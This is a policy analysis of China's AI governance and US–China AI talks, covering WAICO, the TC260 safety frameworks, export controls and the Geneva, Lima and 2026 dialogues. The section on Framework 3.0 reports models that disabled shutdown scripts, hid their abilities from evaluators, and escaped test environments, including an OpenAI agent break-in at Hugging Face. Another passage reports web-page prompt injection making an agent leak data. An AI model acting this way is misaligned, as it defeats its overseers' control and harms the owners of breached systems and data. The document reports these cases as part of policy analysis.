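China argues that a few rich countries and companies are writing the rules for a technology that will affect everyone. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes WAICO as a response to developing countries that want to close the gap in digital technology. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must not create a "new historical injustice". Guterres made a similar point there, telling delegates that every nation needs a seat at the table, but he did not endorse every part of China's plan.

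The complaint has a factual basis, since the Network has one African member and none from Latin America. Most countries will never train a frontier model, but their hospitals, banks and ministries will use models from abroad, and they have had little influence over how developers test those models. WAICO gives 13 African governments a formal place and offers them training. China has outlined about 5,000 training places through regional cooperation centres, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

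US policy has also made China's offer more attractive. In the Central European Institute of Asian Studies collection *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová notes that American policy on foreign access to advanced models has changed quickly and confusingly. A government that might lose access to Anthropic's models has good reason to want an alternative. Chinese open-weight models have an advantage here because nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry has already downloaded.

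That advantage depends on China continuing to publish its best models. Chatham House reports that government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. Restrictions might be sensible on safety grounds, given what recent Chinese models can do in hacking tests. But they would also take away much of what WAICO's members hope to gain, so Beijing may have to choose between limiting access for safety and sharing its best models freely.

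### The critics' case

Critics see WAICO mainly as a source of Chinese influence. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that China uses such bodies to make its own approach seem normal. That approach gives each state control over information within its borders, with little regard for human rights law. He does not expect WAICO to replace existing forums, but he thinks it can train officials and build networks whose members then argue for China's positions elsewhere, including at the UN.

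In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a way to push developing countries towards Chinese models and infrastructure. WAICO's second priority, matching buyers with suppliers, gives her argument some support, because China is by far the strongest AI developer among the members and would be the natural supplier in most matches.

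This kind of influence is not unusual. Countries that build institutions generally expect to benefit from them, and the United States chaired the Network and encourages its allies to buy American technology. WAICO's members can also use what China offers without adopting its censorship rules. Brazil, Kenya and Senegal, for example, have freer media than China and can accept the training without the politics. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will allow real diversity or lead members to adopt Chinese standards by default. Much will depend on who runs and funds the Secretariat and how the Council votes.

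The criticism that WAICO does little about frontier risk is better supported. It prioritises access and development, and few of its members have the laboratories to test an advanced model. On present evidence, Blablová calls it an institutional container for things China was already doing with individual countries. The projects Xi announced at the launch included seminars, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI. These could be useful, but they would not help anyone detect a model that assists with biological weapons.

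A defender of WAICO could reply that an organisation for developing countries should deal with the problems those countries actually have. Its members also have an interest in frontier safety, because they are likely to run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, beyond the developer's control. Blablová suggests that WAICO could promote more rigorous testing of such models, and its Council has the power to set up a group to do this. WAICO could begin by asking Chinese developers to publish safety results before members adopt their models.

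Schaefer also doubts that the organisation will gain much traction, because China's earlier attempts to found bodies for technology governance have not been particularly successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign up. Membership has grown from 29 to 38 since July, but nearly all the identified newcomers resemble the original members. Georgia, which also has close ties to Europe, is a partial exception. Quartz (2026) compared the original 29 with the 35 members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains for chips and AI. The two groups do different work, so their relative sizes are weak evidence of which country is winning the argument over governance.

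### Does China avoid groups that the United States leads?

A common reading of this record is that China joins where the UN or a broad membership gives it weight, and stays out of groups that the United States leads. This fits its record on permanent bodies well. China supported the UN panel and founded WAICO, and it is outside the Network, the American declaration on military AI and Pax Silica. But its absence is not always its own choice, since the founders of the Network did not invite it and Pax Silica exists largely to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers.

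The theory explains China's choices on declarations less well. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit where Britain had picked the guests, and it co-sponsored a UN resolution that American diplomats had written. The clearest problem is that China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, and the first REAIM text but not the second. Each later text had about as many signatories as the earlier one, including several developing countries in Seoul's case, and the type of host had not changed much either.

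Both later texts were more specific, one about thresholds for severe risks and the other about military decisions. The texts China has signed since, in Paris and New Delhi, were general again. This suggests that Beijing considers what a document might later oblige it to do, as well as who else is taking part. There are only a handful of cases, though, and China may not have had the chance to sign at Seoul in May 2024.

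China has made at least one commitment more concrete than anything in the summit declarations. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. China negotiated those terms directly with the United States, without a text prepared by a Western host. A plausible explanation is that China accepts precise duties when it has helped to write them.

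Guterres's framework would test that, because it would combine the forum China prefers with the kind of detail it has usually avoided. Chinese negotiators could shape the text from the start, and would have to decide whether "independent oversight" could include foreign experts examining a Chinese model before its release, which no Chinese company is known to have allowed.

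## How seriously does China's government take catastrophic AI risk?

China's government takes catastrophic AI risk seriously enough that its top leaders have warned of it and official guidance includes it, but the government does not yet require developers to test their models for such risks. Its concern has grown since 2024 and has led to the most practical action on cyberattacks, which already threaten Chinese networks.

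The case for US–China dialogue is stronger if Beijing is genuinely worried about catastrophic AI risk, because the two governments then have a shared interest to negotiate over. If Beijing is feigning concern, talks may only give China time or technical knowledge.

### What Chinese leaders have said

Official warnings appear in texts of very different weight.

| Text | Date | What it says | Force |
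|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership's policy document | Jul 2024 | China should set up a system to oversee AI safety | Instructs officials; no duties for companies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Sep 2024 | Future AI might compete with humans for control | Guidance |
| Framework 2.0 | Sep 2025 | Adds the principle of "preventing loss of control" | Guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Developers should be able to detect and block improper behaviour | Regulators' guidelines, not a law |
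| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | Jul 2026 | AI should "always remain under human control" | Sets political priorities |
| Framework 3.0 | Sep 2026 | China should study shared norms on catastrophic risks | Guidance |

None of these requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it. A Party document or a speech by Xi can still matter more than a minor regulation, because ministries use it to decide what to work on.

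The people warning about AI risk in China have become more senior. *AI Safety in China #19* reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven officials, warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo that April and warned of loss of control at the World AI Conference in July, according to Concordia AI. A year later, Xi attended the conference and told officials to pay close attention to AI's risks. He again called for human control of AI at the White House in September, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026), and in Shenzhen in November.

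Xi had already called for human control in his governance initiative of October 2023. The phrase is also ambiguous. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026), of the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, asks whose control Xi means. Lee argues that the party-state worries first about losing its own control over information and social order.

A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports that argument. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development.

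Chinese diplomats have been less consistent. Before the May 2026 summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". On 14 September, the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's essay on AI's dangers (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Amodei had described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, so the ministry had reasons to object that were unrelated to safety.

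### Three versions of the safety framework

On the day of that rebuke, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its own warning about AI that might escape human control. TC260 writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework said it could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, but it contained few measures against these dangers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival (The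 Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a less distant scenario. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, or escaped a test environment and broke into real systems. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website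 that hosts AI models.

The same document calls innovation and development the "first priority". It covers hallucinations, bias and data leaks at length. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Most of the text is technical advice for Chinese developers and users, which suggests the framework is more than a diplomatic exercise, although the passage on export controls does serve China's trade policy.

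Carnegie Endowment researchers noted that version 2.0 was not binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Work on such standards has since progressed, mainly for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Standards and emergency planning

TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. A report from the committee proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, on subjects such as testing agents and how several agents can work together safely. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the report was mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and cascading failures. The committee's report also included limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control. Zhou Bowen chairs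 a new standards group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

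Officials have also shown they can react quickly to a popular product. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick an AI agent called OpenClaw into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, and the phrase got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

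Planning for a larger emergency is less advanced. China published a standard for responding to AI emergencies in September 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the standard did not explicitly address frontier risks. Framework 3.0 calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems but does not create them.

### What the rules leave out

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its binding rules mostly concern content, personal data and consumer protection. One recent rule bans AI companions for minors. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the Cyberspace Administration did not rush to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and has preferred to exert influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned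 AI but gave developers no new binding duties. Chinese standards allow but do not require companies to commission outside safety tests. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, which suggests that any binding rules are still some way off.

Developers disclose little on their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and nine models had results by launch (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). The companies may have run tests in private. Many of the older models must also have been too weak to be dangerous, so the figure probably overstates the problem for the best recent ones. But if the government had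 required publication, far more than nine models would have had results at launch.

Beijing is meanwhile pushing for rapid adoption of AI across the economy. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Lee notes that local officials have their own incentives to build computing centres and show that people are using AI. Officials who must meet adoption targets have little reason to ask for months of safety testing.

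Some government advisers consider loss of control a lesser priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the risk medium to low in a safety report because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Framework 3.0 suggests that official thinking has shifted since then. China's arms control white paper warned about AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but left out AI's role in cyberattacks and in biological and nuclear weapons.

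The Chinese state has few people working on catastrophic AI risk. Lee finds that China's frontier-risk specialists have far less authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies, and CnAISDA had no dedicated staff in 2025. Lee also sees little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces favour restraint.

### How much safety research does China produce?

Chinese scientists are publishing much more on frontier safety than they did two years ago. Concordia AI tracks technical papers from Chinese research groups on subjects such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over six months and found that 11 groups produced a large share of them. Concordia AI published the latest edition in July 2026.

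| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 (average) |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the two later figures. The increase is almost fourfold, though single months can be unusually high or low. The count doesn't measure quality, and Chinese output on AI in general has grown too, so safety's share of the total may have risen much less. Most of the research groups are at universities, so their papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists take the subject seriously but only indirect evidence about the government.

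The research has had mixed effects on the models. Concordia AI, which also tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

### Would Beijing limit foreign access to its best models?

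A government that gives something up to reduce a risk shows its concern more clearly than one that only publishes guidance. For China, the clearest candidate is a limit on open-weight models, which would put some of the benefits of open release at risk. Open release wins Chinese companies goodwill, investment and talent, and may bring business to China's cloud services. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that it also helps companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves.

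In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says the talks covered both closed and open models and that any limits might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making stealing or leaking AI technology a national security offence.

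Legal experts had already proposed such limits at a roundtable in May, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or remain unreleased. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may adopt a tiered system.

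On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that added 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). It would also ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict those that find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft applies when companies deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but exempts access through an application programming interface, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers.

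The exemption makes sense for safety, since a developer can monitor such customers and cut them off, but it makes equal sense for sales. Most of the other items protect Chinese secrets or industrial advantages, and the July meetings reflected fear that Washington might use Mythos against China. The ban on malicious code most resembles a measure against catastrophic misuse, because it would apply even to models that contain no secrets.

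The draft had not stopped open releases by late October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download while the proposal was still pending (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Their effect on open releases depends largely on whether the final list includes general models that can write attack code as tools for generating it.

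### Three readings of Beijing

Analysts who believe the concern is real expect it to grow as models become more capable. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted in July 2026 that China would probably have dangerous models within six months, and that it would then face the same incentives as the United States and become more cautious about open weights, because models that can attack American networks can also attack Chinese ones. The export draft and Framework 3.0 fit this prediction. The continued release of models with strong hacking abilities counts against it, though the six months are not over.

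A more cynical view is that China talks about AI safety because it is diplomatically useful. Such talk lets China present itself as responsible, win friends among developing countries and complain about American export controls without restraining its own companies. Few specialists hold this view without qualification. China Media Project comes closest. It stresses that the Party's political goals for AI constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, but it still supports dialogue on catastrophic risks.

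China's lack of binding tests supports the cynical view that Beijing says a lot about AI risk abroad and does almost nothing at home. The guidelines on agents, the standards work and Chen's essay are evidence against that view, because they address Chinese officials and developers. So is China's response in September to Amodei's call for a slower pace. A government that trailed the United States and cared only about catching up might have welcomed the call, but Chinese state media described it as a "Cold War playbook".

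Lee offers a third explanation, which is that Chinese institutions have conflicting priorities. The security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration want control, while the planning agency and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. Analysts from Trivium China gave a similar account on the Sinica Podcast in July, saying the state weighs competitiveness against cybersecurity and controllability. On this view, Beijing will act against AI risks that threaten networks or social order and resist anything that slows adoption.

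Lee's reading fits the record best. China has produced rules for agents, limits on AI companions and a proposed ban on exporting hacking tools, but it has not required tests for loss of control or for help with biological weapons. Lee was writing at the end of September 2026, though, and so was mostly explaining past events. The main later test is the October draft, which also fits. Lee concedes that the camps overlap, since the Cyberspace Administration supervises the committee that wrote the framework and every institution answers to the same Party leadership. A binding rule that delayed a leading Chinese model over loss of control would be strong evidence that Lee had underestimated the concern.

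### Does Washington do better?

The American government's statements are much more dismissive of AI risk than China's. In September 2026 President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. In Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

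American actions have been stronger than those statements suggest. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable once new safeguards were in place. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a similar contrast in diplomacy, where American officials discussed limits that Trump rejected in public.

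| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's public position | Warns of risks and calls for human control | Rejects constraints on AI |
| Binding national checks before release | Yes, mainly on content | None |
| Government tests for dangerous capabilities | State-backed institutes run some | CAISI and others test under voluntary agreements |
| Limits on foreign access to models | Proposed | Imposed in June 2026, then partly lifted |

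Neither China's national government nor the US federal government requires developers to show that a new model cannot cause a catastrophe, so the lack of this requirement is no more reason to dismiss China's concern than to dismiss the US government's. The United States has a better record of testing its leading models for dangerous capabilities before release, although companies participate voluntarily.

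Chinese analysts are also suspicious of American motives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because America was ahead, and that it would put American values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) accepts that both countries have reasons to cooperate on safety, but interprets Bessent's plan as partly an attempt to write the world's rules.

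## What did official US–China talks on AI achieve between 2023 and 2025?

Official US–China talks on AI produced one formal meeting and one statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The meeting, held in Geneva in May 2024, ended without an agreement. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the statement in Lima that November. China had not said this before, but the statement was not binding and neither government can check whether the other observes it. The two governments held no second round of talks and did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026.

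### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Both governments announced talks on AI but described them differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists them among several kinds of dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk. According to the same document, Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests.

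Washington had reportedly hoped for more. Before the meeting, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two leaders were about to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and set up no formal talks on the subject. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign policy official. From then on, the two governments dealt with AI risk in general through a meeting of officials and with nuclear weapons through a private conversation.

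### The Geneva meeting

The officials' meeting took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, about nine people from each side talked for seven hours in Geneva, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. His team included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency (NDRC), the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

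The two governments had announced slightly different agendas. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reports that American officials said the delegations would discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety", what it was doing at home, and international governance. The officials did not expect a joint statement. *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2024) lists the Chinese agenda as the risks of the technology, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could include export controls.

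Each government published its own summary, or readout, after the meeting. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the Chinese version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
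| Subject | AI safety and managing risk | Risks, global governance, and AI in economic and social development |
| International rules | Build a "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Use the United Nations as the "main channel" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

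Neither government mentioned the other's complaint. Washington gave no examples of Chinese misuse, but according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, it probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Beijing complained mainly about American limits on advanced chip sales.

Four participants later gave a blunter account to the *Los Angeles Times* for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Washington proposes limits on any capability. He also thought they found extreme risks abstract because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI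 policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubted that China was so uninterested in the most advanced systems. He thought it had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

These accounts are all American. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, from August 2024, reports how the talks looked to many Chinese specialists, who suspected Washington of trying to lock China into second place. They considered the risks distant, whereas export controls were already harming Chinese companies. In both the American and Chinese versions, Beijing wanted to talk about chips and Washington did not. The whole Chinese government probably didn't share its delegation's attitude to runaway AI, since China's first AI Safety Governance Framework warned four months after Geneva that future AI might seek power.

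In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), a Biden administration official said the AI discussions had "paved the way" for the two countries to co-sponsor each other's UN resolutions. The American resolution passed two months before the Geneva meeting, so the meeting itself could have helped only the Chinese one, although earlier preparatory contacts may have helped the American one too. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that Geneva produced no significant results, but that the delegations did identify areas of risk, which he does not name, that needed further work.

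### What Biden and Xi said in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima. They did not issue a joint document. The White House published its account as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry published two accounts on the same day, first *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and a few hours later *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

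| | On nuclear weapons | On other military AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The leaders affirmed a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| China, first account | Same words, but the leaders "stressed" the need | Nothing |
| China, second account | Same words as the White House | They stressed the need for "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

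The first Chinese account also left out the need to address AI's risks and make it safer, which appears in the other two accounts. The ministry published both points later that day, so it had probably just shortened the first version.

The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons is very narrow. It does not mention AI, although both governments placed it in their passages on AI. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the systems that inform that decision, such as software that interprets radar signals or recommends targets. A false alarm from such a system could mislead the person making the decision, and the decision would still be under human control as the statement defines it. The United States had promised more on its own in 2022, when it said it would keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Some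 press reports said that Biden and Xi had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond what either government published.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. He would add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and bring in Britain, France and Russia, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

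### Why one sentence took a year

In a 2023 speech, Sullivan called for a global accord on human control of nuclear weapons, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. Although few people would argue against such control, Sullivan writes that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says this was because Beijing is sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would be publicly breaking with its partner.

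Lawfare suggests another obstacle. The United States had already made its promise in 2022 and had nothing new to offer in exchange, and people tend to value a proposal less when it comes from a rival. A similar sentence in the American declaration on military AI was also putting other governments off, so American diplomats removed it in November 2023.

Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse much the same principle at the Seoul summit on military AI. When reporters in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

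His private channel with Wang probably contributed more to the statement than the Geneva dialogue did. AI Safety in China credits the dialogue with producing it, but ThePrint reported in November 2024 that the delegations in Geneva were not thought to have discussed nuclear decisions. The Japan Times did report that both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. But sharing that aim is much easier than negotiating a text, and neither government listed any defence officials in its delegation.

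### Was the Lima statement worth anything?

Neither government can tell whether the other is keeping its word. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but human control depends on secret software and procedures inside each country's command centres. Even an inspector with full access would have to decide what counts as control. An officer given two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation formally makes the decision but may contribute little to it. The readouts do not define human control or provide for any exchange of information.

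Some think neither country gave anything up by making the statement, because neither planned to let a machine start a nuclear war. Before the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said such a commitment seemed "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other decided, and that Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to say so.

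Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He later described the statement as "a breaking of the seal".

The nuclear statement required almost no concession from the United States, but it was a new public position for China. Xi did not accept it at Woodside, which suggests that it required some concession from Beijing. Sullivan is therefore right that it was a real diplomatic step, but there is no evidence that it changed how either country runs its nuclear forces. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) likewise calls the results of the whole period "modest" and the nuclear statement the most significant of them. Much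 of the statement's value also depended on a second step, which the two governments did not take in the following 18 months.

### Why the talks stopped

The change of administration is the obvious explanation. In May 2024, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, warned that Donald Trump might suspend the talks if he won. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue them, but it took a more hands-off view of AI and did not seem very interested. Many in Washington saw AI as a race that only one country could win. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

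But Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva and did not hold a second round either. Geopolitechs had reported that the two governments agreed to hold one, but they still had no agenda that both wanted. Beijing would not treat AI risk separately from export controls, and Washington would not bargain over the controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal, which would have eased its chip limits in return for Chinese safety commitments. He thinks it was right to reject the deal. The United States would have given up something measurable for promises that are hard to check. Without such a deal, though, Chinese officials had little reason to return to a conversation that they considered academic.

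In 2025 the trade conflict took priority, and the two governments' exchanges about AI focused mainly on chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. That autumn China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers need. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October but did not restart the AI dialogue. Interest revived only in April 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. By then they had no working channel for discussing it, and in May their officials were again exploring the emergency line that the two countries' leaders had discussed at Woodside.

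### Agenda, delegations and follow-up

Many Americans blame the failure in Geneva on who attended. Singer writes that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent foreign policy experts, and MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch. They want future delegations to combine senior officials with specialists.

Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, while Yang was responsible for relations with the United States, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing those relations. But Chhabra and Center were not engineers, and Yang had brought the agencies that regulate and promote AI in China. Those agencies could have discussed model testing if their leaders had wanted them to. More scientists would have helped only after both governments had agreed on what to discuss.

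The AI talks also had much weaker follow-up than the other two subjects on which Biden's officials had concentrated at Woodside.

| Subject | Arrangement after Woodside | Results by November 2024, according to US officials |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal drugs | Working group and police cooperation | China put controls on 55 drugs and ingredients and arrested suspects whom US courts had indicted |
| Military contacts | Regular defence talks and calls between commanders | Each country notified the other before an intercontinental missile launch |
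| AI | One meeting | The nuclear statement, and support for each other's UN resolutions |

Biden's officials had reason to present their own diplomacy favourably, and AI was the newest of the three subjects. Still, the drug and military talks had specific tasks, so each government could see whether the other had kept its promises. Regular contact also does not guarantee good behaviour in a crisis. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a line meant for such emergencies.

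Talks can be useful even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue lets Washington see where China is going with AI and what is failing there (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But that benefit depends on meeting regularly, and in Geneva the two governments announced no date for another meeting, no working group and no tasks for either side.

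## What did the United States and China agree on AI in 2026?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Each government published both promises at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The only exchange on public record took place in New York a few days before that visit. They promised to hold the next one in November, but there is no public record that it took place. Officials were still setting up the channel on 10 November.

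### Why the talks resumed

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, gave both governments a specific danger to discuss. At Geneva two years earlier, American officials had raised risks that their Chinese counterparts considered academic. Mythos raised a more practical problem, because such a model could be used to attack a bank or a power company in either country.

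The best evidence that Mythos influenced American officials comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC during the May summit that the model was a "step function jump", or sudden leap in ability, according to a transcript by Geopolitechs. He expected similar leaps from OpenAI and Google within months. He said the "two A.I. superpowers" would therefore start talking, partly to keep such models away from "non-state actors", a term that includes criminals and terrorists.

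Chinese officials also feared that the US government itself might use Mythos against China. So both governments had an interest in keeping dangerous tools from third parties, but each had reason to fear the other.

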